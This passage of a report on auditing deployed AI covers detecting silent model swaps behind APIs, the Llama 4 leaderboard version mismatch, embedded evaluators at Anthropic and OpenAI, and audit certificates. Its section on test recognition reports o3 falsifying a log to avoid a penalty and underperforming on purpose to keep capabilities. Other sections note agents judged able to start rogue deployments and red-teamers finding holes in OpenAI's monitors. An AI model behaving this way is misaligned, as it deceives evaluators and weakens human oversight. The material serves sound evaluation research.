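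None of this helps if a provider recognises the audit and sends its requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test whose requests do not form a detectable pattern. The auditor gets one answer to each prompt from the endpoint and ranks it by probability among answers from a local copy of the model. If the models match, every rank should be equally likely. The test typically needs 100 answers per prompt from the local copy, along with the copy's internal scores (*DiFR*, 2025). An outsider could therefore use it on Llama but not on a closed model.

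*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind log-probability tracking, describes a cheaper method that also needs only text. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely next token, so the same prompt normally produces the same first token every time. For some prompts, termed "border inputs" in the paper, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the servers' arithmetic determine which one the model picks. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, after which the endpoint returns the same token every time.

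To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different replies. The auditor then samples each one 50 times as a reference and three times at every later check. Suppose five border inputs each produce one of two tokens with equal probability. If nothing has changed, all three replies to a given prompt will agree a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

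| Method | What the endpoint must provide | Detection score (AUC) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, original settings | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature zero | Text | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |

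The first three scores come from a benchmark with five models and the last two from an extended version with nine, so small differences between the groups mean little. The large difference in cost is more informative. Model Equality Testing scored only 0.61 at a cost of $2.20 a year.

The border-input study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Customers who kept using the old name would have received answers from the newer model.

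Eight changes in 23 days would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. But the period was short, and the two studies used different endpoints and rules for counting a change, so this is weak evidence that providers now change models more often. The method also doesn't work on every endpoint. A search of 131 endpoints found border inputs on 78%, and two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, which kept the auditor from seeing the first token.

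Chauvin and colleagues recommend using cheap monitoring to trigger fuller investigation. If an evaluator tested a model in March and the monitor raises an alarm in May, the evaluator should run the March tests again. Because the monitor runs every day, its alarm threshold needs to account for repeated checks.

### When evaluators receive a different version

Evaluators often have good reasons to test a special version, such as a model without safeguards or a pre-release checkpoint. But the results can mislead people who assume they describe the released product.

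In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the score put Maverick ahead of GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then discovered that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement had credited the score to an "experimental chat version", as Interconnects' *Llama 4* points out, but a reader could easily miss the phrase or assume that the difference was minor.

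An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, but the released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had almost the same score. LMArena can also adjust for length and formatting, and with that adjustment the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth. Either Meta's tuning had improved more than the presentation, or the adjustment missed much of what voters liked about the style.

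In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said that it had changed its rules and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. According to AiNews, Meta replied that it had been experimenting with a version optimised for chat, which also did well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions and said that unfinished software had caused the uneven quality people saw on other services. That may explain the differences between services, but by Meta's own account the leaderboard entry was a different version from the released model.

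Anyone could check the released Maverick because Meta had published its weights. With a closed model, an evaluator could use change detection instead. During the evaluation, they would send a fixed set of prompts to the supplied checkpoint and save the log-probabilities or the replies to border inputs. After the launch, they would send the same prompts to the public endpoint. A match would be good evidence that the weights were the same, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret because a new system prompt or different hardware can also cause one. The evaluator would then have to ask the company for an explanation.

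Cryptography could provide stronger evidence by proving which weights produced an answer. However, according to the log-probability study, one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot. The provider would also have to cooperate.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can mislead evaluators even if its weights, prompt and filters match the product's. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces how signs of such recognition grew in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, during part of its reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The part studied aimed to improve o3's capabilities and came before any safety training.

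During that period, the share of alignment test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model had not trained on alignment tests, and the share stayed at zero on capability tests. The post on OpenAI's alignment blog also describes "metagaming", a broader habit of reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors outside the scenario. Metagaming became more common in both kinds of test, including some in which the model's reasoning did not get longer.

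But a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. In one scenario, o3 had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted in private, and could falsify the copy. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about who might be checking, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. GPT-5.5 likewise kept answering correctly in Apollo's underperformance test, although it suspected it was being tested.

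Safety training affected the two separately as well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 near the end of the capability training with the version that OpenAI released:

| Scenario | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% before, 2.7% after | 95.2% before, 0.7% after |
| Underperforming to avoid losing capabilities | 23.5% before, 54.5% after | 1.7% before, 10.8% after |

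The apparent success in the first row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which. In the underperformance scenario, signs of test awareness grew during capability training when a high score would block the model's release, but not when a low score would block it.

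To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter the recognition while keeping the scenario the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several such experiments. In one, inserting or removing test-aware passages in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. In another, researchers adjusted the signals inside several models to make them more or less aware of a test. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied from model to model, so suspecting a test does not make every model behave better.

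Suppose a model writes that it may be in a test in half of its test runs, and misbehaves in 1% of those runs and 5% of the others. The measured rate would be 3%. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, the rate there could be closer to 5%. That estimate assumes that suspicion caused the difference, and that the model suspected nothing whenever it didn't mention a test. An evaluator can check the first assumption by running the same scenarios with the model's statements of suspicion removed, but the second is much harder to check.

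One of the two main ways researchers measure recognition is to ask a model to classify a transcript as a test or real use. This shows what the model can detect when prompted, and recent models score well above chance. The ability grows with model size, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). These measurements can mislead if the real transcripts came from other models, because the model may then be detecting differences in writing style. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore uses transcripts from each model's own deployment as its reference and corrects results based on transcripts from a mixture of models.

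The other approach is to look for suspicion that the model expresses unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the released models that have spontaneously reasoned about being in an alignment test. A second model usually scores the reasoning. In the procedure that *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reproduces, the second model judges whether the reasoning shows awareness of being assessed, and merely describing the task does not count. This avoids the errors of a keyword search but still misses awareness that the tested model never writes down.

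### Ordinary accounts and real conversations

An evaluator who signs up as an ordinary customer, without telling the company, gets a version that customers get, because the company cannot prepare a special model for tests it doesn't know about. One account may not be representative, though, because companies try out updates on a small share of users and chatbots can remember earlier conversations. Using several new accounts reduces both problems.

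The usual limits of a public account still apply, and the company may close an account that is repeatedly used to request forbidden information. An evaluator could get the company's permission in advance without revealing the test dates or the accounts. The company would then know that some tests were coming but not which requests were part of them.

A model may recognise a contrived scenario even when the test is kept secret from the company, whichever account it comes from. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to find out what leads models to recognise its tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the institute collected records of its own staff's work with Claude Code and used them as examples of real use. This allowed it to distinguish model suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the simulated surroundings.

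Evaluators can make a test's surroundings more realistic, for example with more believable files and tools, but the task itself is harder to disguise. Many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a well-informed model could reasonably identify the task as a likely test, however realistic the files are.

The institute could use its staff's records without reading customers' private conversations, but people at a government AI laboratory are not typical users. Companies have much more varied records. OpenAI checked samples of its own traffic and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. None of the confirmed cases showed the model correctly identifying that it was in real use.

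At a rate of 0.03%, someone who read 10,000 random replies would find about three cases, and estimating the rate to within 20% would take more than 300,000 replies. OpenAI flagged possible cases and then had people confirm them, so its figures leave out any cases that weren't flagged. For an outside evaluator, the bigger obstacle is privacy. Removing names is often not enough, because people describe their illnesses, jobs and families in ways that identify them. Removing those details as well makes the conversation less realistic.

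A company could instead run the evaluator's scoring program on its own servers and return only the totals. That would keep the conversations private, but the evaluator would have to trust the company to choose the sample fairly and could not read doubtful cases. Real conversations also rarely contain the situations that matter most in a safety test, such as an agent finding a password it should not use. An evaluator can add such a password to a copy of a real coding session, but the addition may let the model detect the test.

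## Evaluators with standing access inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has continuing access to a developer's internal systems and staff. They therefore have to take less on trust than an evaluator who receives only totals from the company. Anthropic described its first full arrangement of this kind in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November.

An audit team usually gets a finished or nearly finished model, and bounty participants attack whatever the rules let them reach. A team inside the company can also examine checkpoints the company never releases, incident records and the software that monitors the company's own AI agents, and can talk to the people who built these systems. It has time to follow up, too. If a model starts cheating on its tasks halfway through training, the team can compare checkpoints from before and after, read the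 training data used in between and ask an engineer what else changed. Apollo could hardly have done this in its three days with GPT-6 Astra. But a small internal team cannot match the variety of methods that hundreds of bounty participants use.

Deep access is worth much less without enough time to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. They spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident.

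### METR's team at Anthropic

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators. On October 15, the company said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

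Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The company withholds model architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The team works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

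Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing the redacted text. METR had a weaker position when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had to approve METR's post.

The right to object publicly is still a limited remedy, since readers learn that METR disagrees but cannot judge who is right. The disagreements are also likely to concern important evidence, because information the companies regard as intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks, according to a person familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Reuters. For example, if a new training method taught a model to hide its reasoning, the details would be a trade secret but also relevant to safety.

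Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Another source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On October 14, the day before the announcement, METR published a proposal asking developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the scope and limitations of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

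Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. The company is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
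- The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator there so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks of whether models behave as intended. NPR reported that Accenture's evaluators have access similar to an employee's, but in its October account Anthropic described only METR as having that level of access. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

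### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements cover a first phase focused on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. OpenAI said each assessor would receive what its evaluation needed, which could include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers.

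Apollo has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If the pilot began when OpenAI announced it, it will end in mid-March 2027. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and has divided this into four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
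2. Strong evaluations and adversarial tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Each claim covers a gap in the others. A model may pass every test because it recognises the tests, so Apollo also needs records of what the model did in ordinary work. A clean record is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught an attempt, which is why the fourth claim matters. Apollo plans one report on the incentives in training and another on the remaining three claims.

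METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, monitoring data and records of the model's attempts at tasks, and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

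OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors. In the previous test, which METR described on October 22, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to get past the system that watches OpenAI's internal agents for misalignment. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Transluce, a research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations from the later stages of training, to see what they miss and how OpenAI could improve them. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer,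 but the public should not expect the same sort of independent verdict from Goodfire as from Apollo.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The rule is stricter for evidence from conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for two days during training. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the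 report, but it also gives OpenAI considerable influence over any finding that depends on what someone saw or heard.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Systems | Roughly those open to the company's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits on access | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
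| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI approves employees in advance and must know before others have substantive conversations |
| Publication | No veto, with redactions in narrow categories | Redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes several researchers who think the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.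 She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked.

Mother Jones also objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the research teams, and that it gives each assessor different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz is more positive about the work. He praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but he too says the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment.

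Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

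OpenAI's approach makes sense for an evaluator with a specific question. Transluce does not need every Slack message to find a gap in a set of alignment tests. But an assessor limited to approved people and documents depends much more on knowing in advance where to look than an employee, who can stumble on a problem in a colleague's message and ask about it. On the reported terms, the critics are right that this is not employee-like access. Anthropic's terms for METR are considerably closer to it, although Anthropic also chose its evaluator and decided what to keep off limits.

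### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a less intensive kind of repeated access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what non-public information to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

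METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered what harm they could do, whether they might attempt it and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

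This is a judgement about what was plausible, and METR did not report an actual rogue deployment. The period it assessed ended on March 16, which predates the models involved in most of the summer's incidents. The report is a useful baseline for the next exercise, in which METR could compare the same companies under similar conditions.

Companies could not veto the public report, but they could withdraw from the pilot without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company took part and left. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It says its other redactions removed some interesting supporting details but nothing important to the conclusions.

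### How fast Anthropic improves its models

METR's largest published result from longer access is about the pace of development at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied the company's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, published on November 5, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

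In a narrower calculation based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate of progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider because this interval doesn't account for problems with the index. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster.

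With access to unreleased models, METR estimated a larger speed-up than the 1.7 times reported in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5. METR attributes the difference to the newer models it could include. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once without becoming faster overall.

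METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, this estimate suggests it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier rate without the extra help from AI. Anthropic's researchers mainly used the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

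In informal Slack polls, staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity, saying that the latest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual speed does not translate directly into company-wide progress. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs and AI makes everything else 12 times as fast, the whole project would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

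METR found no evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. Its researchers also disagreed about how to interpret some of the data.

Readers cannot examine these disagreements closely, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used that right extensively. METR says it removed most of the evidence it considered most useful for its conclusions, including the analysis of possible obstacles. It acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

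Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but it also means the company being evaluated decides which evidence is too dangerous to share.

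McCandlish also said that the study began well before the embedding arrangement and is separate from it. The study shows what 11 weeks of data and interviews can reveal, but its heavy redactions do not indicate how Anthropic will apply the narrower categories agreed for the six-person team.

### How much of this concerns deployed products

Very little of this work examines the products that people use. The Frontier Risk Report is about agents inside the companies, and the November study is about how quickly Anthropic develops new models. Apollo, METR and Goodfire are studying training, internal use or both at OpenAI. Transluce's work is closer to the released product because it will review the alignment tests that help OpenAI judge models before release, but it won't examine ChatGPT in use.

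METR can report on incidents and practices at Anthropic, which may include some that affect customers, and Faculty's adversarial tests could cover deployed models. But METR cannot see customer data, so its access does not let it study how a model behaves in real conversations. Someone who wants to know whether Claude gives parents dangerous advice about painkillers still needs to test the product or rely on Anthropic's analysis of its traffic.

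If training rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, the released version may also hide them from users. Evaluators embedded in the company might find the cause before release, but only tests of the product could show how often users encounter the behavior.

### Dependence, money and secrecy

METR says its need for good relationships with the companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Some of this is ordinary editorial caution, but METR also cites the need for good relationships as its reason for letting companies withdraw silently.

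METR has nevertheless published findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid. Scripps News reported that METR reviewed the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much development had accelerated. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. These examples are evidence that METR can criticise a company that gives it access, though they cannot show what it left out.

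METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments or model evaluations, but companies provide access and tokens that it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It relies on donations and in August reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. This is a large sum for a non-profit, but METR also has to fund research on AI capabilities, monitoring and incidents across the industry. Goodfire has a different relationship with OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

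Money does not solve the shortage of people and time. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have bigger teams of resident examiners. Anthropic also drew the comparison with bank examiners, but admitted it was imperfect. Another difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator the bank did not choose.

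The team cannot review everything, as Krell points out, but it can find serious problems in the parts it examines. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The team's small size is a bigger weakness when it finds nothing, because readers may mistake an unexamined area for a safe one. A report should therefore state which systems, training runs and incidents the evaluators examined.

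Companies also have good reason to worry about leaks. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, which supports Anthropic's decision to provide its own hardware and METR's decision to keep the team separate.

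These precautions protect secrets but do not help readers judge a redacted finding. A second, unconnected evaluator could reduce that problem by reading the unredacted evidence and publishing whether it agrees. Readers would then no longer have to rely on a single organisation's interpretation, and Anthropic would not have to reveal how it trains its models.

### Whether employees will speak

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

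Whatever the reason for them, the three dismissals at OpenAI could discourage other employees from reporting problems, because those employees will think about what happened to colleagues who worked on safety. Evaluators cannot easily measure this effect, since people who stay silent do not appear in their records. Boise State Public Radio does not report that OpenAI fired the three for talking to evaluators, and the dismissals alone do not show that the company punishes people for doing so.

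Apollo's terms may add to the reluctance. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee could not criticise a manager's decision to the team without the company knowing about the conversation in advance. The private interviews that METR proposed in October would avoid this, at least for employees whom the evaluators chose to interview.

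OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can request an official statement about anything they learn informally. These options help an evaluator who already knows whom to ask, but they do much less for an employee who knows about a problem the evaluators have never heard of and is afraid to raise it in front of the company.

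## How often to test, and what laws and standards require

Even an evaluator with permanent access has to decide what to retest and when. Nobody has the resources to repeat every test after every change, and an annual audit would miss most temporary faults. Several proposals, one technical standard and a few laws now address how often to test.

### Matching the schedule to the pace of change

Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing faster-changing subjects more often. Auditors would study governance and other slow-changing matters once or twice a year. After a training run, a release or an incident, they would check whether the company had followed its own rules and made a sensible decision about the risk. Automated monitoring would alert them whenever the system moved outside the limits they had certified.

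Research on internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls and reports to its board, supports the same order. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because new versions and jailbreaks keep appearing. Findings about access controls and logging last longer, and those about governance last longest. Governance audits also cost least and delay releases least.

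This makes governance audits attractive to a company, but they are the least direct check on how a model behaves. A company can follow sound release rules and still release a model that gives dangerous advice.

Governance can also fail while the written rules stay the same. xAI said the change behind Grok's replies about South Africa had circumvented its review process. An auditor who read only the description of that process might have found nothing wrong. The auditor would do better to pick 30 recent changes at random and check who approved each one. If a tenth of changes had skipped approval, the sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

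### Four levels of assurance

A schedule does not tell readers how much confidence to place in a finding. For that, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with rough costs that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal information | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
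| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections as well | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

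An audit's AAL describes how sure the auditor is of the findings, not how well the company did. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's own tests and use change detection to confirm that they examined the model in use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system.

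The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead people about the overall risk. The main product may have strong filters while a preview for business partners has weak ones. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out as an agent with tools. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any filters.

Real arrangements do not match the levels exactly. METR's team at Anthropic has standing access that resembles AAL-3, but an AAL-3 auditor could examine any area of concern, including those that Anthropic keeps off limits.

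### One certificate and three events

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the changes that would require a new evaluation. When a condition no longer holds, the certificate would be downgraded or marked for review. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes. Information security and aviation already have similar rules, although AI products change far more often than aircraft.

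Suppose an auditor examines a pharmacy chain's assistant in March. The certificate names the model version, the content filter and the only tool, which searches medicine leaflets. It contains three findings:

- **Doses:** the assistant gave no dangerous doses in answer to 1,000 varied questions, so the failure rate on such questions is probably below 0.3%.
- **Customer data:** the assistant cannot send customers' details to anyone, because it has no tool for sending anything.
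- **Approvals:** a safety manager approved all of the 30 recent changes that the auditor sampled.

In April, the company adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. In May, it gives the assistant a tool for emailing summaries to customers' doctors. In June, a customer reports that the assistant gave dangerous doses in 12 of 200 answers to questions in Spanish. The certificate's status should then change as follows:

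| Event | Doses | Customer data | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | Under review until automated tests pass | Valid | Valid if the manager approved the change |
| Email tool | Under review until automated tests pass | Lapses at once, pending specialist tests | Valid if the manager approved the tool |
| Report about Spanish | Suspended once the auditor reproduces the flaw | Valid | Valid |

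By its wording, the certificate still applies after the prompt change because it does not list the prompt as a condition. But a shorter answer may leave out the maximum dose, so the auditor should have listed the prompt. Before the new prompt goes live, the company can automatically test the assistant on the 1,000 questions and some new ones. If the results are as good as in March, the auditor can add the new prompt to the certificate without a full audit.

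The email tool removes the basis for the finding about customer data, so that finding is no longer valid, even if nobody has yet managed to misuse the tool. Before release, specialists should try to make the assistant email private details to a stranger, including by hiding instructions in text it reads. The finding remains valid in any shops where the company keeps the old version available.

The assistant may not have changed before the report about Spanish. If none of the auditor's 1,000 questions was in Spanish, the assistant may already have had this flaw in March. A certificate that lapses only when the configuration changes would stay valid despite the report, so it also needs a rule for credible reports of flaws.

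The auditor should reproduce the flaw before suspending the finding, since otherwise a competitor could get it suspended with a false report. This need not take long, because at a failure rate of 6%, 50 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. The auditor should then tell people who rely on the certificate and check whether any other finding came from the same English questions.

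### Why "material change" is hard to define

Financial auditors can judge whether an error is material, meaning large enough to matter, partly by comparing it with a sum of money. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing has no agreed equivalent. They also warn auditors not to overreact to every change.

The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. A short instruction about reply length lowered the scores of Anthropic's coding assistant, while one of the large statistical shifts that Chauvin and colleagues detected was probably harmless.

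A company could instead call a change material if it worsens test results by some fixed amount. The company would then have to run the tests to know whether a change is material, and it would miss any effect the tests do not measure.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the company reviews any weekly update that raises the rate of dangerous answers by more than 10% over the previous week's, and each update raises it by 5%. No update triggers a review, but after 20 weeks the rate is about 2.7 times what it was. The company can catch this increase by comparing each update with the certified version.

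A change can matter for one finding and not for another, as the email tool did. It can also happen outside the product. If the pharmacy chain opens shops in a country where doctors prescribe different medicines, the March questions no longer represent what customers ask.

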